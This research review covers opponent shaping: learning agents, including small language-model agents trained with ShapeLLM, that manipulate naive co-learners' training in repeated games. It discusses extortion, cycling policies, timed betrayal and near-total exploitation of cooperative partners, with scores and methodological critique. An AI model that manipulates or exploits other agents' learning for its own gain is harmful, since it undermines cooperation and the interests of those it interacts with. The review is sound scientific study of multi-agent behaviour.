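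This is the clearest evidence that M-FOS can exploit a best reply. When Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under zero-determinant extortion. They report only M-FOS's average of −0.71, which is what an extortion factor of 3 would earn against a player who always cooperates. That player would get −1.57. Nobody had programmed the strategy into M-FOS, and Dharna and colleagues include it among their examples of learning systems that rediscover ideas from game theory. Human theorists had found this one only ten years earlier.

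Other training methods lead to similar strategies. Meulemans and colleagues trained LOLA agents to look 20 updates ahead, froze one of the resulting policies, and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy got the learner to cooperate on unfair terms. Since the policy could not change, it could not teach the learner one habit and then switch to exploiting it. Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents directly against naive learners and again found strategies close to zero-determinant extortion, even when the agents began by always defecting.

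Balaguer and colleagues found that The Good Shepherd's fixed mechanism outscored LOLA and the familiar fixed strategies. This result is weaker evidence about best replies, because the learners had only 50 updates and may have spent part of the trial still learning to cooperate.

### How a learner falls below −2

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is lower than any score extortion can impose on a player that responds well to it. To explain this, Lu and colleagues looked at how M-FOS's policy changed during a trial. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating reliably, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner's policy swung back and forth in response.

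The one-number learner shows why switching can work better than either policy alone. Suppose it is cooperating fully and has a learning rate of 0.1. The shaper defects for one episode, getting 0 per round while the learner gets −3. The learner's update lowers its chance of cooperating to 0.9. In the next episode, the shaper plays tit-for-tat and both players get −1.1 per round. The learner's update returns it to full cooperation, and the shaper defects again.

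Over each pair of episodes, the shaper averages −0.55 and the learner −2.05, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Each of the learner's updates is a sensible response to the previous episode, but the shaper has changed its policy by the next one. Over a full trial of 100 episodes, starting with five episodes of tit-for-tat to teach cooperation, the shaper averages −0.58 and the learner −2.02. In the same trial, the best fixed extortion strategy gives the shaper −0.69 and the learner −1.81.

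The shaper's gain depends on the learner moving only part of the way toward its best reply after each episode. If the learner instead switched fully to the best reply to the policy it had just faced, one episode of defection would make it defect throughout the next, and the shaper would earn only −2 by playing tit-for-tat. The shaper would average −1 over the cycle, no better than with honest cooperation and worse than with steady extortion. Faster learning would remove the shaper's reason to keep switching, but the learner could still be extorted, as M-FOS's result against the look-ahead co-player suggests.

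M-FOS scores −0.51, slightly less than an ideal extortion strategy could earn against an opponent that responds perfectly. The size of its gain can therefore be explained without a delay in the opponent's learning, though a delay is still needed to explain the naive learner's loss. LOLA's score of −2.09 also suggests a delay.

In the matrix games, M-FOS observes only the policies from the previous episode and has no count of episodes, so it switches according to the learner's current behavior. The losses above therefore don't come from a betrayal timed for the end of the trial, unlike those in the earlier ten-episode example.

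Agents with a long memory can behave differently. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, agents trained with the researchers' own learning rule, COALA-PG, first got naive learners to defect rarely and then exploited them towards the end of the trial. The same kind of network trained with M-FOS's gradient rule defected from the beginning and earned less. The researchers attribute this to the way naive learners average over many games played in parallel. A single move in one game has only a small effect on the learner's next update, and M-FOS's rule gives the current episode's reward too much weight compared with these small later effects. When the batch of games is large, the benefit of shaping almost disappears from the gradient.

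M-FOS's success in the tournament thus depended partly on exact scores and on seeing its co-player's policy after every episode. Press and Dyson had expected a player who varies its strategy to move slowly, because it would need time to work out how the other player was behaving. M-FOS could respond immediately because it already had that information.

### Shaper in the finite game

Khan and colleagues removed both advantages. In their finite version of the game, the shaper has to infer everything from the moves it observes. The co-player is a naive learner with a small table of probabilities, which it updates with PPO. They tested each shaper on 20 new learners. As before, the cooperation rates in the results table are calculated from the scores.

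| Pairing | First agent's score | Learner's score | First agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper and naive learner | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd and naive learner | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% |

Shaper scores far above −0.5, the most a fixed strategy can get against a best reply, and close to the 0 it would get by defecting against a partner that always cooperates. The learner scores 0.8 less per round than it would by always defecting. Among the prisoner's dilemma results, this is the strongest evidence that a shaper can profit when its partner fails to correct itself.

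It is less clear why the learner keeps cooperating. It can learn to defect, since two copies trained together end up defecting in every round. But a learner that almost always cooperates may try defecting too rarely to get much evidence that defecting would raise its reward. Its updates would then be slow even though its losses were large. A different learning algorithm might escape much sooner. A learner with low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as its best single action in hindsight, could not stay this far below −2. The −2.8 therefore reflects the weaknesses of this learner as well as the strength of Shaper.

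It is also unclear whether the averages cover the whole trial. Khan and colleagues describe them as converged rewards, which may exclude the early episodes in which Shaper was still teaching the learner to cooperate. Shaper would have earned less reward in those episodes, so its average over a complete trial could be lower.

By the definition used here, only Shaper and M-FOS exploited the learner, although Khan and colleagues say that all three shapers reached extortion-like policies. The Good Shepherd did better than its partner, but its score of −1.0 was no higher than mutual cooperation would have given it. M-FOS's −0.6 isn't directly comparable with the −0.51 from the original tournament, because Khan and colleagues used a different learner, trained M-FOS with evolution strategies, and gave it a memory of all earlier episodes. Their result still shows that M-FOS can exploit a learner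 from sampled play, so the failure that Meulemans and colleagues observed probably comes from the gradient rule, not the idea of the meta-game.

### When the co-player stops learning

A shaper can also gain from a partner that doesn't learn, if the partner's fixed policy is too cooperative. The earlier test, in which Khan and colleagues froze the co-player after two episodes and Shaper switched to defecting, gives an idea of how much a shaper can gain this way.

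In this test, Shaper averaged −0.8 per round and the frozen co-player −2.0. Without memory across episodes, the shaping agent averaged −1.25 and the co-player −1.75, so memory raised the shaping agent's average by about 0.45.

Shaper doesn't seem to have switched to defection completely. If both of its averages cover the same rounds, they imply that it still cooperated in about 40% of them, while its co-player cooperated in about 80%. Cooperating may have been worthwhile against some of the frozen policies, or Shaper may sometimes have failed to detect that its co-player had stopped learning. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

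Shaper scored −0.8 against the frozen co-players, much less than the −0.1 it scored against those that kept learning. After only two updates from a random start, many of the frozen policies would have been far from fully cooperative, and Shaper could no longer make them more cooperative. The co-players did better when frozen, averaging −2.0 compared with −2.8 when they kept learning. Unless the two tests differed in some other important way, these learners would have lost less to Shaper if they had stopped learning after two updates.

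## Does the exploitation carry over to other games?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can profit through extortion, which works even when its partner makes the best possible reply, and it can also profit while the partner is still learning that reply. Other games remove one or both of these opportunities. In matching pennies, a shaper can gain only while its partner is learning, but in Chicken it can do very well against a partner that replies perfectly. In the Stag Hunt, it has nothing to gain from exploitation. Results from these games, and from grid worlds where agents have to move around before they can cooperate or defect, range from heavy exploitation to an almost equal split.

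### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The players therefore have nothing to cooperate on, and exploitation means averaging more than zero. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner, equivalent to winning 60% of rounds. It scored about the same against LOLA (0.19) and M-MAML (0.22). LOLA scored only 0.02 against the naive learner because it gradually moved to choosing heads or tails with equal probability, which is safe but wins nothing on average. M-FOS kept the learner swinging between heads and tails and anticipated each shift.

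For example, suppose the one-number learner shows heads with probability *p*, wins when the coins differ, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the shaper shows heads throughout an episode, the slope of the learner's reward with respect to *p* is −2, so *p* falls by 0.2. If *p* starts at 0.6, the shaper shows heads and averages a reward of 0.2. The learner moves to 0.4, so the shaper shows tails and averages 0.2 again, which sends the learner back to 0.6. The shaper can repeat this cycle because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each of the learner's updates responds to the previous episode.

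The learning rate limits what the shaper can earn this way. Let *x* = 2*p* − 1 be the learner's bias towards heads, and let *u* be 1 when the shaper shows heads and −1 when it shows tails. The shaper's average for the episode is *xu*, and the update changes *x* by −4η*u*, where η is the learning rate. Squaring the new value of *x* and rearranging gives

shaper's average = 2η + (*x*² before the update − *x*² after it) / 8η

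Over many episodes the differences in *x*² cancel out, so the shaper can earn an average of at most 2η per round, or 0.2 for a learning rate of 0.1. M-FOS's score matches this only by coincidence, since its learner had five probabilities to adjust.

In the prisoner's dilemma, slow learning gave the shaper more time to exploit an outdated habit. Here, a slow learner stays closer to the even mixture and loses less, unless it starts with a strong bias that fades slowly. A re-test by Lee and colleagues fits this pattern. Their copy of M-FOS earned 0.19 against a learner with a step size of 0.1, and 0.47 in a tournament against a learner with a step size of 1. The tournament also used shorter trials, so the step size may not explain the whole difference.

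Khan and colleagues report much larger gains in their finite version of the game, where Shaper averaged 0.9 per round and M-FOS 0.8. The Good Shepherd averaged zero, as expected of a fixed policy in this game. Their learner took large steps, which probably explains part of the increase. Episodes also lasted 100 rounds, long enough for a shaper with memory to respond to the learner's current habits during play. The original M-FOS, by contrast, had to choose its policy before each episode.

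Shaper's success depended on the kind of learner it played against. It scored above 0.7 when Lee and colleagues checked their copy of it, but only 0.13 in their tournament. The naive learner in the tournament followed exact gradients instead of estimating them from sampled play, as Shaper's training partners had. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used matching pennies to test language-model shapers.

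### Chicken and the Stag Hunt

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, each gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −100.

M-FOS averaged 0.97 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.03, so M-FOS must have gone straight in nearly every round while the learner swerved. The shaper gains by committing to a course before its partner does, and slow learning has little to do with it. Against a driver who always goes straight, a learner that swerves with probability *p* has an expected payoff of −100 + 99*p*. This rises so steeply with *p* that a learning rate of 0.1 would take the learner to full swerving in a single update. Swerving is also the best reply, so a faster learner would only start swerving sooner.

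Other agents can also exploit M-FOS. M-FOS began each trial with a random policy, and after one update against most random policies, LOLA went straight with high probability. M-FOS could then do no better than swerve, and it averaged −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, the result reversed, and M-FOS scored 0.5 while LOLA scored −1.5.

Those two scores show roughly how M-FOS won. The players' payoffs add up to zero unless they crash, when they lose 200 points in total. A combined average of −1 therefore means they crashed in about 0.5% of rounds, equivalent to half an episode in a trial of 100 episodes. We would expect this if M-FOS went straight from the beginning and LOLA, starting from a random policy, needed one episode to learn to yield.

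When two LOLA agents played each other, they scored an average of −85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Lu and colleagues suggest that LOLA keeps going straight whether or not its opponent swerves.

The ability to exploit naive learners in Chicken can therefore be a handicap against other opponents. Lee and colleagues used milder payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS averaged 3.91 against a naive learner, which got 0.98. But M-FOS came last in the tournament overall because several other opponents didn't yield, while the naive learner came second.

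Lee and colleagues also tested the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Catching the stag pays each player 4. If one player hunts hare while the other waits for the stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing. M-FOS averaged 3.93 and its naive partner 3.94. Shaper got 3.82 and its partner 3.85. Both shapers maximised only their own reward, as they had in Chicken, but in the Stag Hunt no outcome pays more than cooperation.

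### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, in which Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA, has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma but adds movement. Each player has a colour. A player gains one point for any coin it picks up and loses two when the other player takes a coin of that player's colour, so cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. The experiments below use a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, and after each pickup a new coin of the same colour appears on a random square. If both players take every coin they can reach, each scores zero on average.

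Over a 16-episode trial, Lu and colleagues' M-FOS scored 44.26 (about 2.8 per episode), while a naive learner trained with PPO scored −24.62 (about −1.5 per episode). The learner took a growing share of coins in its own colour as the trial went on, which suggests that M-FOS influenced what it learned instead of just reaching the coins first.

A negative score in the Coin Game is harder to interpret than a score below −2 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player cannot protect itself by defecting, because the other player can still take its coins, so the learner might have lost just as much without learning anything.

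Khan and colleagues later compared several agents in their own version of the game. The scores below are averages per episode against a naive learner.

| First agent | First agent's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Naive learner, fully trained and then frozen | 0.70 | −0.30 |
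| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The payoff for mutual cooperation is not fixed, because it depends on how efficiently the players collect coins. But M-FOS trained by evolution strategies and its partner averaged about 2.7 each, so cooperation can give each player at least roughly that much. By this standard, Shaper and the Good Shepherd clearly exploited the learner. If the two versions of the game are comparable, the original M-FOS result is borderline, because the learner it played against did badly but M-FOS scored only about what it might have by cooperating.

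Shaper's play resembled extortion. It took its own colour first about 15% of the time, or 25% when the learner had already taken the learner's own colour. Even when it was regularly taking coins from a cooperative learner, it took its own colour about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues think the learner would probably have learned to defect if Shaper had never returned its cooperation.

They also warn of two flaws in the game. One is that an experienced agent can win by stopping a beginner from learning. Late in a shaper's training, each beginner meets an agent that has played many times and can reach every coin first. A beginner that never picks up a coin has little to learn from. Khan and colleagues found that beginners coped better when the display always placed them at the centre of the grid, and checked that these beginners learned to collect about as many coins as their experienced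 opponents.

The table also includes a frozen naive learner, which was skilled at collecting coins but had no training in shaping. It earned only 0.70 against a beginner, so skill alone doesn't explain Shaper's 4.63. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison for their earlier experiment.

The other flaw is that a shaper can succeed without memory. The Good Shepherd has no memory in this game, yet it earned more than Shaper. Khan and colleagues attribute this to positions from which an agent can infer what just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just taken the other's coin, since the only other way to reach this position is a random start with a probability of 0.12%. An agent can therefore punish defection without remembering it. Khan and colleagues conclude that the game is a poor test of shaping over long sequences of actions.

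The exploitation is reproducible, but its size varies a great deal. Shaper's median score was 3.46 and its learner's was −1.73, so some learners lost far more than the typical one. Shaper's mean and median differ by more than its published standard deviation of 0.66, which is impossible if all three describe the same runs. If the means and medians do come from the same runs, the published figure is probably a standard error, and the true spread is much wider. When Lee and colleagues ran Lu and colleagues' original code, M-FOS scored 70.89 and the learner −75.00, far more lopsided than the published result, although only two of their three training runs passed their test.

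### The prisoner's dilemma on a grid

Melting Pot is a suite of environments for testing groups of learning agents. In one of them, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, which set their chance of cooperating when they meet. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins, for example, has a 25% chance of cooperating. An agent starts a meeting by firing a beam at another agent that holds at least one coin. Both then receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs based on their coins. They freeze for five steps, see each other's coins, and start again from new positions with the coins back in place.

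Each agent sees only part of the grid and cannot see the other's coins before they meet. Khan and colleagues built an eight-by-eight version without walls, the largest on which they had the resources to train the shapers. The Melting Pot original is 23 by 15 and has walls. They also built a matching pennies version with the same movement rules. The table gives average scores per episode against a naive learner, with the first agent's score before the learner's.

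| First agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Naive learner, fully trained and then frozen | 6.33, 6.96 | −0.17, 0.17 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

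In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper and its partner each scored about four times as much as two naive learners did. The Good Shepherd and the evolved M-FOS also did better than naive learners, but their partners scored much higher than they did. None of the three exploited its partner in the sense used here.

Shaper achieved this by controlling which coins the learner could find. During the first 20 episodes it picked up almost every coin on the grid, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with mostly cooperate coins, which earned it some reward when it met Shaper, so it learned to collect more of them. Later in the trial, cooperate coins made up about 60% of the learner's collection and 40% of Shaper's, compared with about 10% for agents that learned without a shaper. A shaper in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can only make defection less rewarding, but here it could also make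 defection difficult by taking the defect coins.

In the matching pennies version, Shaper still gained 0.14 per episode at the learner's expense. Two naive learners trained together ended up almost as far apart, at −0.10 and 0.10, so Shaper's small gain is weak evidence of exploitation.

### Why do the outcomes differ?

Payoffs explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues used the same shaping method and the same kind of learner in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, and whether the learner lost or gained depended on the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff in the Stag Hunt, so a selfish shaper that can bring it about has no reason to aim for another outcome. The success of a fixed shaping policy also seems to depend on the payoffs, since the one that Balaguer and colleagues trained beat the best simple strategies only in the prisoner's dilemma.

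But Shaper pushed a learner's score to −2.8 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and split the gains almost equally in the grid game. Both games reward defection against a cooperator, so the incentive to exploit a partner cannot by itself explain the difference.

A shaper's ability to block its partner may matter more. In the Coin Game, a shaper gains a point for each of its partner's coins it takes, and loses nothing if the partner never becomes competent. On the larger grid, neither agent scores until both have picked up a coin and met. Khan and colleagues point out that this gives a shaper a reason to speed up its partner's learning. A partner that gained little from meetings might also prepare for them more slowly, which would reduce the shaper's total even if the shaper did better in each meeting. This dependence may have protected the learner, but that is a conjecture. Khan and colleagues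 did not run the versions needed to test it, either one with a fixed number of meetings or one in which the shaper cannot remove the defect coins.

The learner's speed is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. When Khan and colleagues extended the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma to 1,000 episodes, twice the length used in training, the learner slightly overtook Shaper, by 22.40 to 21.94. Given the uncertainty in both scores, this could be chance. In the Coin Game, they let trials run for 5,000 episodes, but the extra time did not enable the learner to escape exploitation. It ended up worse off, at −4.84 against Shaper's 5.21.

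Some of the generosity on the grid probably comes from training failures. M-FOS was trained to maximise its own score, but it got 15.49 while its partner got 23.88. Shaper scored 22.44, so a much better result was possible. Khan and colleagues say that M-FOS's network could represent strategies as complex as Shaper's, and they conjecture that its more complicated design made good strategies harder to find. The training algorithm also mattered, since M-FOS scored about twice as much with evolution strategies as with PPO.

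The same doubt applies to Shaper. An almost equal split may be the best a selfish agent can do in this game, or it may be where the search happened to stop, and the scores are consistent with both. Until someone finds the highest score a shaper could reach, or at least trains one for much longer from several starting points, the result shows only that shaping can benefit both sides in a larger game, not that larger games make exploitation unprofitable.

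### More than two players

With more than two players, a shaper has to influence several learners that are also reacting to one another. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five players. They tested it in four repeated games, each with 100 rounds per episode and 1,000 episodes per trial. The naive learners were recurrent networks trained with PPO.

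- In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points for each other player who cooperates and 1 point for defecting.
- In Snowdrift, players decide whether to help clear a snowed-in road. Those who shovel share the cost, but everyone benefits, and one shoveller is enough.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, cooperating costs 3 points. If enough players cooperate, everyone gets 5 points, including those who paid nothing.
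- In the Stag Hunt, hunting a stag costs 3 points and succeeds only if enough players join in. Everyone then shares the catch equally, including players who stayed out.

Unlike in the two-player Stag Hunt, players in the last game can benefit from a hunt without joining it. With three players, each gets 3 points if all hunt. If one stays out, that player gets 4 and the other two get 1 each. A selfish shaper therefore has an incentive to exploit the others.

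Souly and colleagues found that a single Shaper exploited its co-players in all four games with three players. The effect was strongest in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. Shaper also raised the group's total reward in most games compared with naive learners alone, and usually by more than LOLA did.

A shaper can exploit its partners and still raise the group's total score. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, everyone gets 1 point if all defect, for a total of 3. If a shaper defects while getting the two learners to cooperate, it receives 5 points and they receive 2 each, for a total of 9. The learners do better than under mutual defection, but they would each get 4 points if all three cooperated. A higher total therefore isn't evidence that a shaper treated its partners well.

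Adding players made shaping less effective. In the larger groups, neither Shaper nor LOLA reliably achieved a higher total payoff for the group than naive learning did. Shaper struggled particularly in the Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where most players must cooperate before anyone benefits. The share of players who must cooperate also matters. In the Tragedy of the Commons, three players must cooperate whether the group has four members or five. If each cooperates at random half the time, a group of four succeeds in 31% of rounds and a group of five in 50%, so the learners are more likely to discover the benefit of cooperation in the larger group.

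Souly and colleagues also put several Shapers in the same group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when Shapers made up about a third of the players, and it fell when they became a majority and exploited the few remaining learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, extra Shapers helped because they could coordinate on which learner would shovel. Extra Shapers did not raise the total in the Tragedy of the Commons or the Stag Hunt, although two Shapers in a three-player game divided the roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting.

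These Shapers had trained together from the start, and none had trained with members of another group. Their coordination may therefore depend on habits that an unfamiliar shaper would not share. *Leading the Pack* is a short workshop paper with five runs per setting. It covers only games in which each move is a direct choice to cooperate or defect, so it doesn't show whether a shaper can exploit several learners when it also has to move around and see what they are doing.

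### A larger economic simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) uses a much richer environment but addresses a different question. Its experiment runs in InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years of climate risk. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing that risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Each company pays the full cost of its own mitigation, but all the companies share the benefit.

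Advantage Alignment changes how an agent evaluates its own actions during ordinary training, whereas M-FOS and Shaper practise on a series of fresh learners. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour would have. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the agent's own recent advantages by the advantage its current action gives another agent. This term favours actions that help others when things have been going well for the agent, and actions that hurt them when things have been going badly. This produces a form of reciprocity that can work with many agents and complicated actions.

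With the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social records produced about the same wealth and mitigation as selfish ones, so private and collective interests conflicted little. Duque and colleagues therefore multiplied the effectiveness of mitigation by 70 to create a conflict. In this version, agents trained with Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including PPO agents with added environmental incentives. They also spent less on mitigation.

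Total wealth doesn't show whether some companies or investors gained at the expense of others, so this result is evidence about cooperation in a larger system, not about exploitation. The method also needs more independent testing. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment's earlier result in the prisoner's dilemma and failed in all six training runs. They had to rebuild that experiment because its code was not public, so errors in their version may have caused the failure.

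## Can language-model agents exploit each other in this way?

The shapers described so far were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. A language model begins with habits from its earlier training and can read the rules before it plays. In 2026, Garcia Segura and colleagues presented what they describe as the first study of shaping between language-model agents at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their shapers exploited a learning partner almost completely in three games. But the models were small and could only answer with a single letter, and some of the results could also be explained more simply, without shaping.

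### Memory in the prompt

Earlier methods don't transfer easily to language models. LOLA and M-FOS are hard to scale up, and Shaper relies on a hidden state, which the transformer networks behind current language models don't have. A transformer keeps only its weights between calls, so any other information about earlier play has to be in the prompt.

The new method, ShapeLLM, writes history and context into the prompt as text. History is the outcome of the previous round. Context is a running count of how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3" after seven rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues used counts because a full record would make the prompt longer with every round. The counts continue after the co-player updates its weights, so they contain indirect evidence of how the co-player is changing. The co-player is a naive learner whose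 prompt contains only the rules and the previous outcome.

Counts leave out the order of events, so a shaper that reads only the counts can't tell whether its partner cooperated early and then stopped or did the reverse. But the counts do show roughly how many rounds have passed, which M-FOS did not know in the matrix games. A ShapeLLM agent could therefore time a betrayal for the end of a trial.

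### The setup

Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with roughly two billion parameters. The researchers trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, and left the original weights unchanged. An agent chose its move by producing one token, such as "C" or "D". Any other token was penalized with a score one point below the game's worst payoff, and the researchers left those rounds out of the results. Invalid tokens made up about 2% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma and fewer in the other two games.

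Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The learner updated after each episode, using PPO on the 100 rounds it had just played across the five games. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated each shaping experiment with five random seeds.

M-FOS and Shaper faced a fresh learner in every trial. The description of ShapeLLM includes no such reset, and the researchers tested each shaper with the learner it had trained alongside, so the two agents seem to have learned together throughout, with the shaper updating less often. If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs was one trial, the learner made at most 1,500 updates, whereas the learners that Khan and colleagues' Shaper trained against made at least 500 million in total. ShapeLLM's method therefore takes far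 less computation, but the shaper was never tested against a learner it had not trained with.

The payoffs also differ from those used so far. In the table, swerving in Chicken and hunting stag in the Stag Hunt count as cooperating.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
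| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Matching pennies keeps its earlier payoffs, and the shaper wins when the coins match.

### Near-total exploitation

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average scores per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
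| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates still loses one point, but the other player gains three instead of two. The scores therefore imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the learner in nearly all of them. With the payoffs used earlier, the same behaviour would earn the shaper −0.04 and the learner −2.93, a slightly more lopsided result than the −0.1 and −2.8 that Khan and colleagues found.

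Extortion can't explain a score this high. With these payoffs, a fixed strategy has to reciprocate at least a third of its partner's cooperation, so it can score at most 3.67 against a partner that plays its best reply. The shaper scored 3.96, and the learner got only a tenth of what it would have secured by always defecting.

The shaper's policy reached this result in three phases over the whole of training. Its rate of cooperation started high and fell sharply, then levelled off while the learner kept cooperating, and finally declined slowly until the shaper hardly cooperated at all. The plateau looks like extortion, since the shaper still cooperated enough to keep the learner cooperating. By the end, the learner no longer benefited from cooperating but continued anyway. M-FOS, by contrast, went from teaching cooperation to exploiting it within a single trial.

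A probable reason, as with Khan and colleagues' learner, is that this learner defected too rarely to discover that defecting would raise its score. Judging by its scores, it defected in at most about 1% of rounds, so a typical update on 100 rounds would include no more than one defection. Its training also applied a standard penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, and the original model may have been unusually forgiving. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the learner's probability of cooperating after each outcome before training, using three pairs of letters as names for the moves. If their results list the learner's own move first, as the prompts do, it cooperated 75% to 89% of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. That was at least as often as after any other outcome. A shaper that defects in every round would keep the learner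 in that situation.

In matching pennies, a score of 0.99 means that the shaper won about 99.5% of rounds, so it must have predicted nearly every move. The two winning outcomes, heads-heads and tails-tails, were equally common. This would happen if the learner always switched between heads and tails after a loss, or if some learners settled on heads and others on tails in different runs. An agent that sees the last outcome can easily beat either kind of learner.

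Unequal learning speeds may have helped the shaper. At the usual learning rate, naive learners in this game settled on fixed moves instead of mixing them, so the researchers cut these learners' rate to a tenth of that. The shaper's rate was then about 2.4 times its partner's. A faster learner might beat a slower one by finding the best reply to how the slower one currently plays, without shaping that play.

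In Chicken, the shaper began to swerve less often early in training, and the learner gave way. When two naive learners played each other, one also ended up yielding, but which one varied between runs. The shaper ensured that its partner was always the one to yield.

### Do cooperative partners lose more?

The letters that name the moves affect how a language model plays, even when the rules are the same. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to create different partners. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked pairs that made the untrained learner choose a given move, such as cooperating or swerving, about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average cooperation rate over the five prompts a learner could see was 75% for the most cooperative partner, but 66% and 33% for the other two, rather than the intended 50% and 25%.

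They conclude that partners who start out more cooperative end up with worse outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners' final scores were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, from the most to the least cooperative. The 95% confidence intervals of ±0.02, ±0.03 and ±0.07 overlap, so the differences could easily be chance. The shapers' scores of 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 don't consistently fall as the learners become less cooperative. Chicken gives slightly better support, because the least cooperative learner got 1.05 and the others 1.00 and 1.01, with intervals of at most ±0.01, but the difference is still at most 0.05 points.

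The main support in the prisoner's dilemma therefore comes from the training curves, which show that shapers stopped cooperating sooner against more cooperative partners. Garcia Segura and colleagues' explanation is that less cooperative partners need to be encouraged for longer. This is plausible and fits the one-number learner, which takes longer to teach when it starts further from cooperation.

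However, the shapers in this comparison also had different training settings. The clipping range, PPO's limit on the size of each update, was 0.2 for the shaper with the most cooperative partner, 0.005 for the next and 0.0001 for the one with the least cooperative partner. A smaller range would by itself make a shaper change more slowly, so distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the runs with identical settings.

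### Is it the shaping that causes the exploitation?

A shaper has more information than a naive learner, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone gives an advantage. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes that reset after each episode, and left its training otherwise unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended up defecting and scored 1.00 each. In matching pennies, their scores stayed near zero, at −0.05 and 0.05.

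In Chicken, the better-informed player appeared to benefit, averaging 2.60 against 1.38 and getting its preferred outcome in 80% of runs. But its partner had also started out swerving more often. When the researchers changed the letters for the partner's moves so that it went straight more often at the start, the better-informed player lost every run, averaging 1.00 against 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent facing a partner with the same letters scored 2.99. This is the most convincing control, because the shaper won from a starting position where a naive learner with extra information had lost.

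The test shows that extra information within an episode is not enough. Garcia Segura and colleagues go further and conclude that shaping requires an agent to observe its partner's learning across episodes and respond to it. But ShapeLLM differs from the better-informed learner in several ways. Its counts last for the whole trial, it maximises the total over five episodes, and it updates less often. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, its learning rate was also a tenth of the learner's, and its clipping range was 2,000 times tighter. Such a slow agent is close to a fixed strategy to its partner, and a fixed strategy can already win a lot in this game. Testing a shaper without the counts, or a naive learner with the shaper's slow settings, would help show which of these differences matters.

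The training settings also favoured the shaper. Results with default settings varied a lot between random seeds, so the researchers adjusted the shaper's training for each game and partner. They kept the learner's settings closer to the defaults, reasoning that nobody controls a real opponent, although they slowed its learning to keep training stable. The scores therefore show what a carefully tuned shaper can do to a learner that nobody tuned for defence.

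Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. When the payoffs appeared in a table instead of a sentence, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53. The shaper still exploited the learner, but the learner's loss relative to always defecting was about half as large as before. Garcia Segura and colleagues think the new format changed how the shaper played at the start of training.

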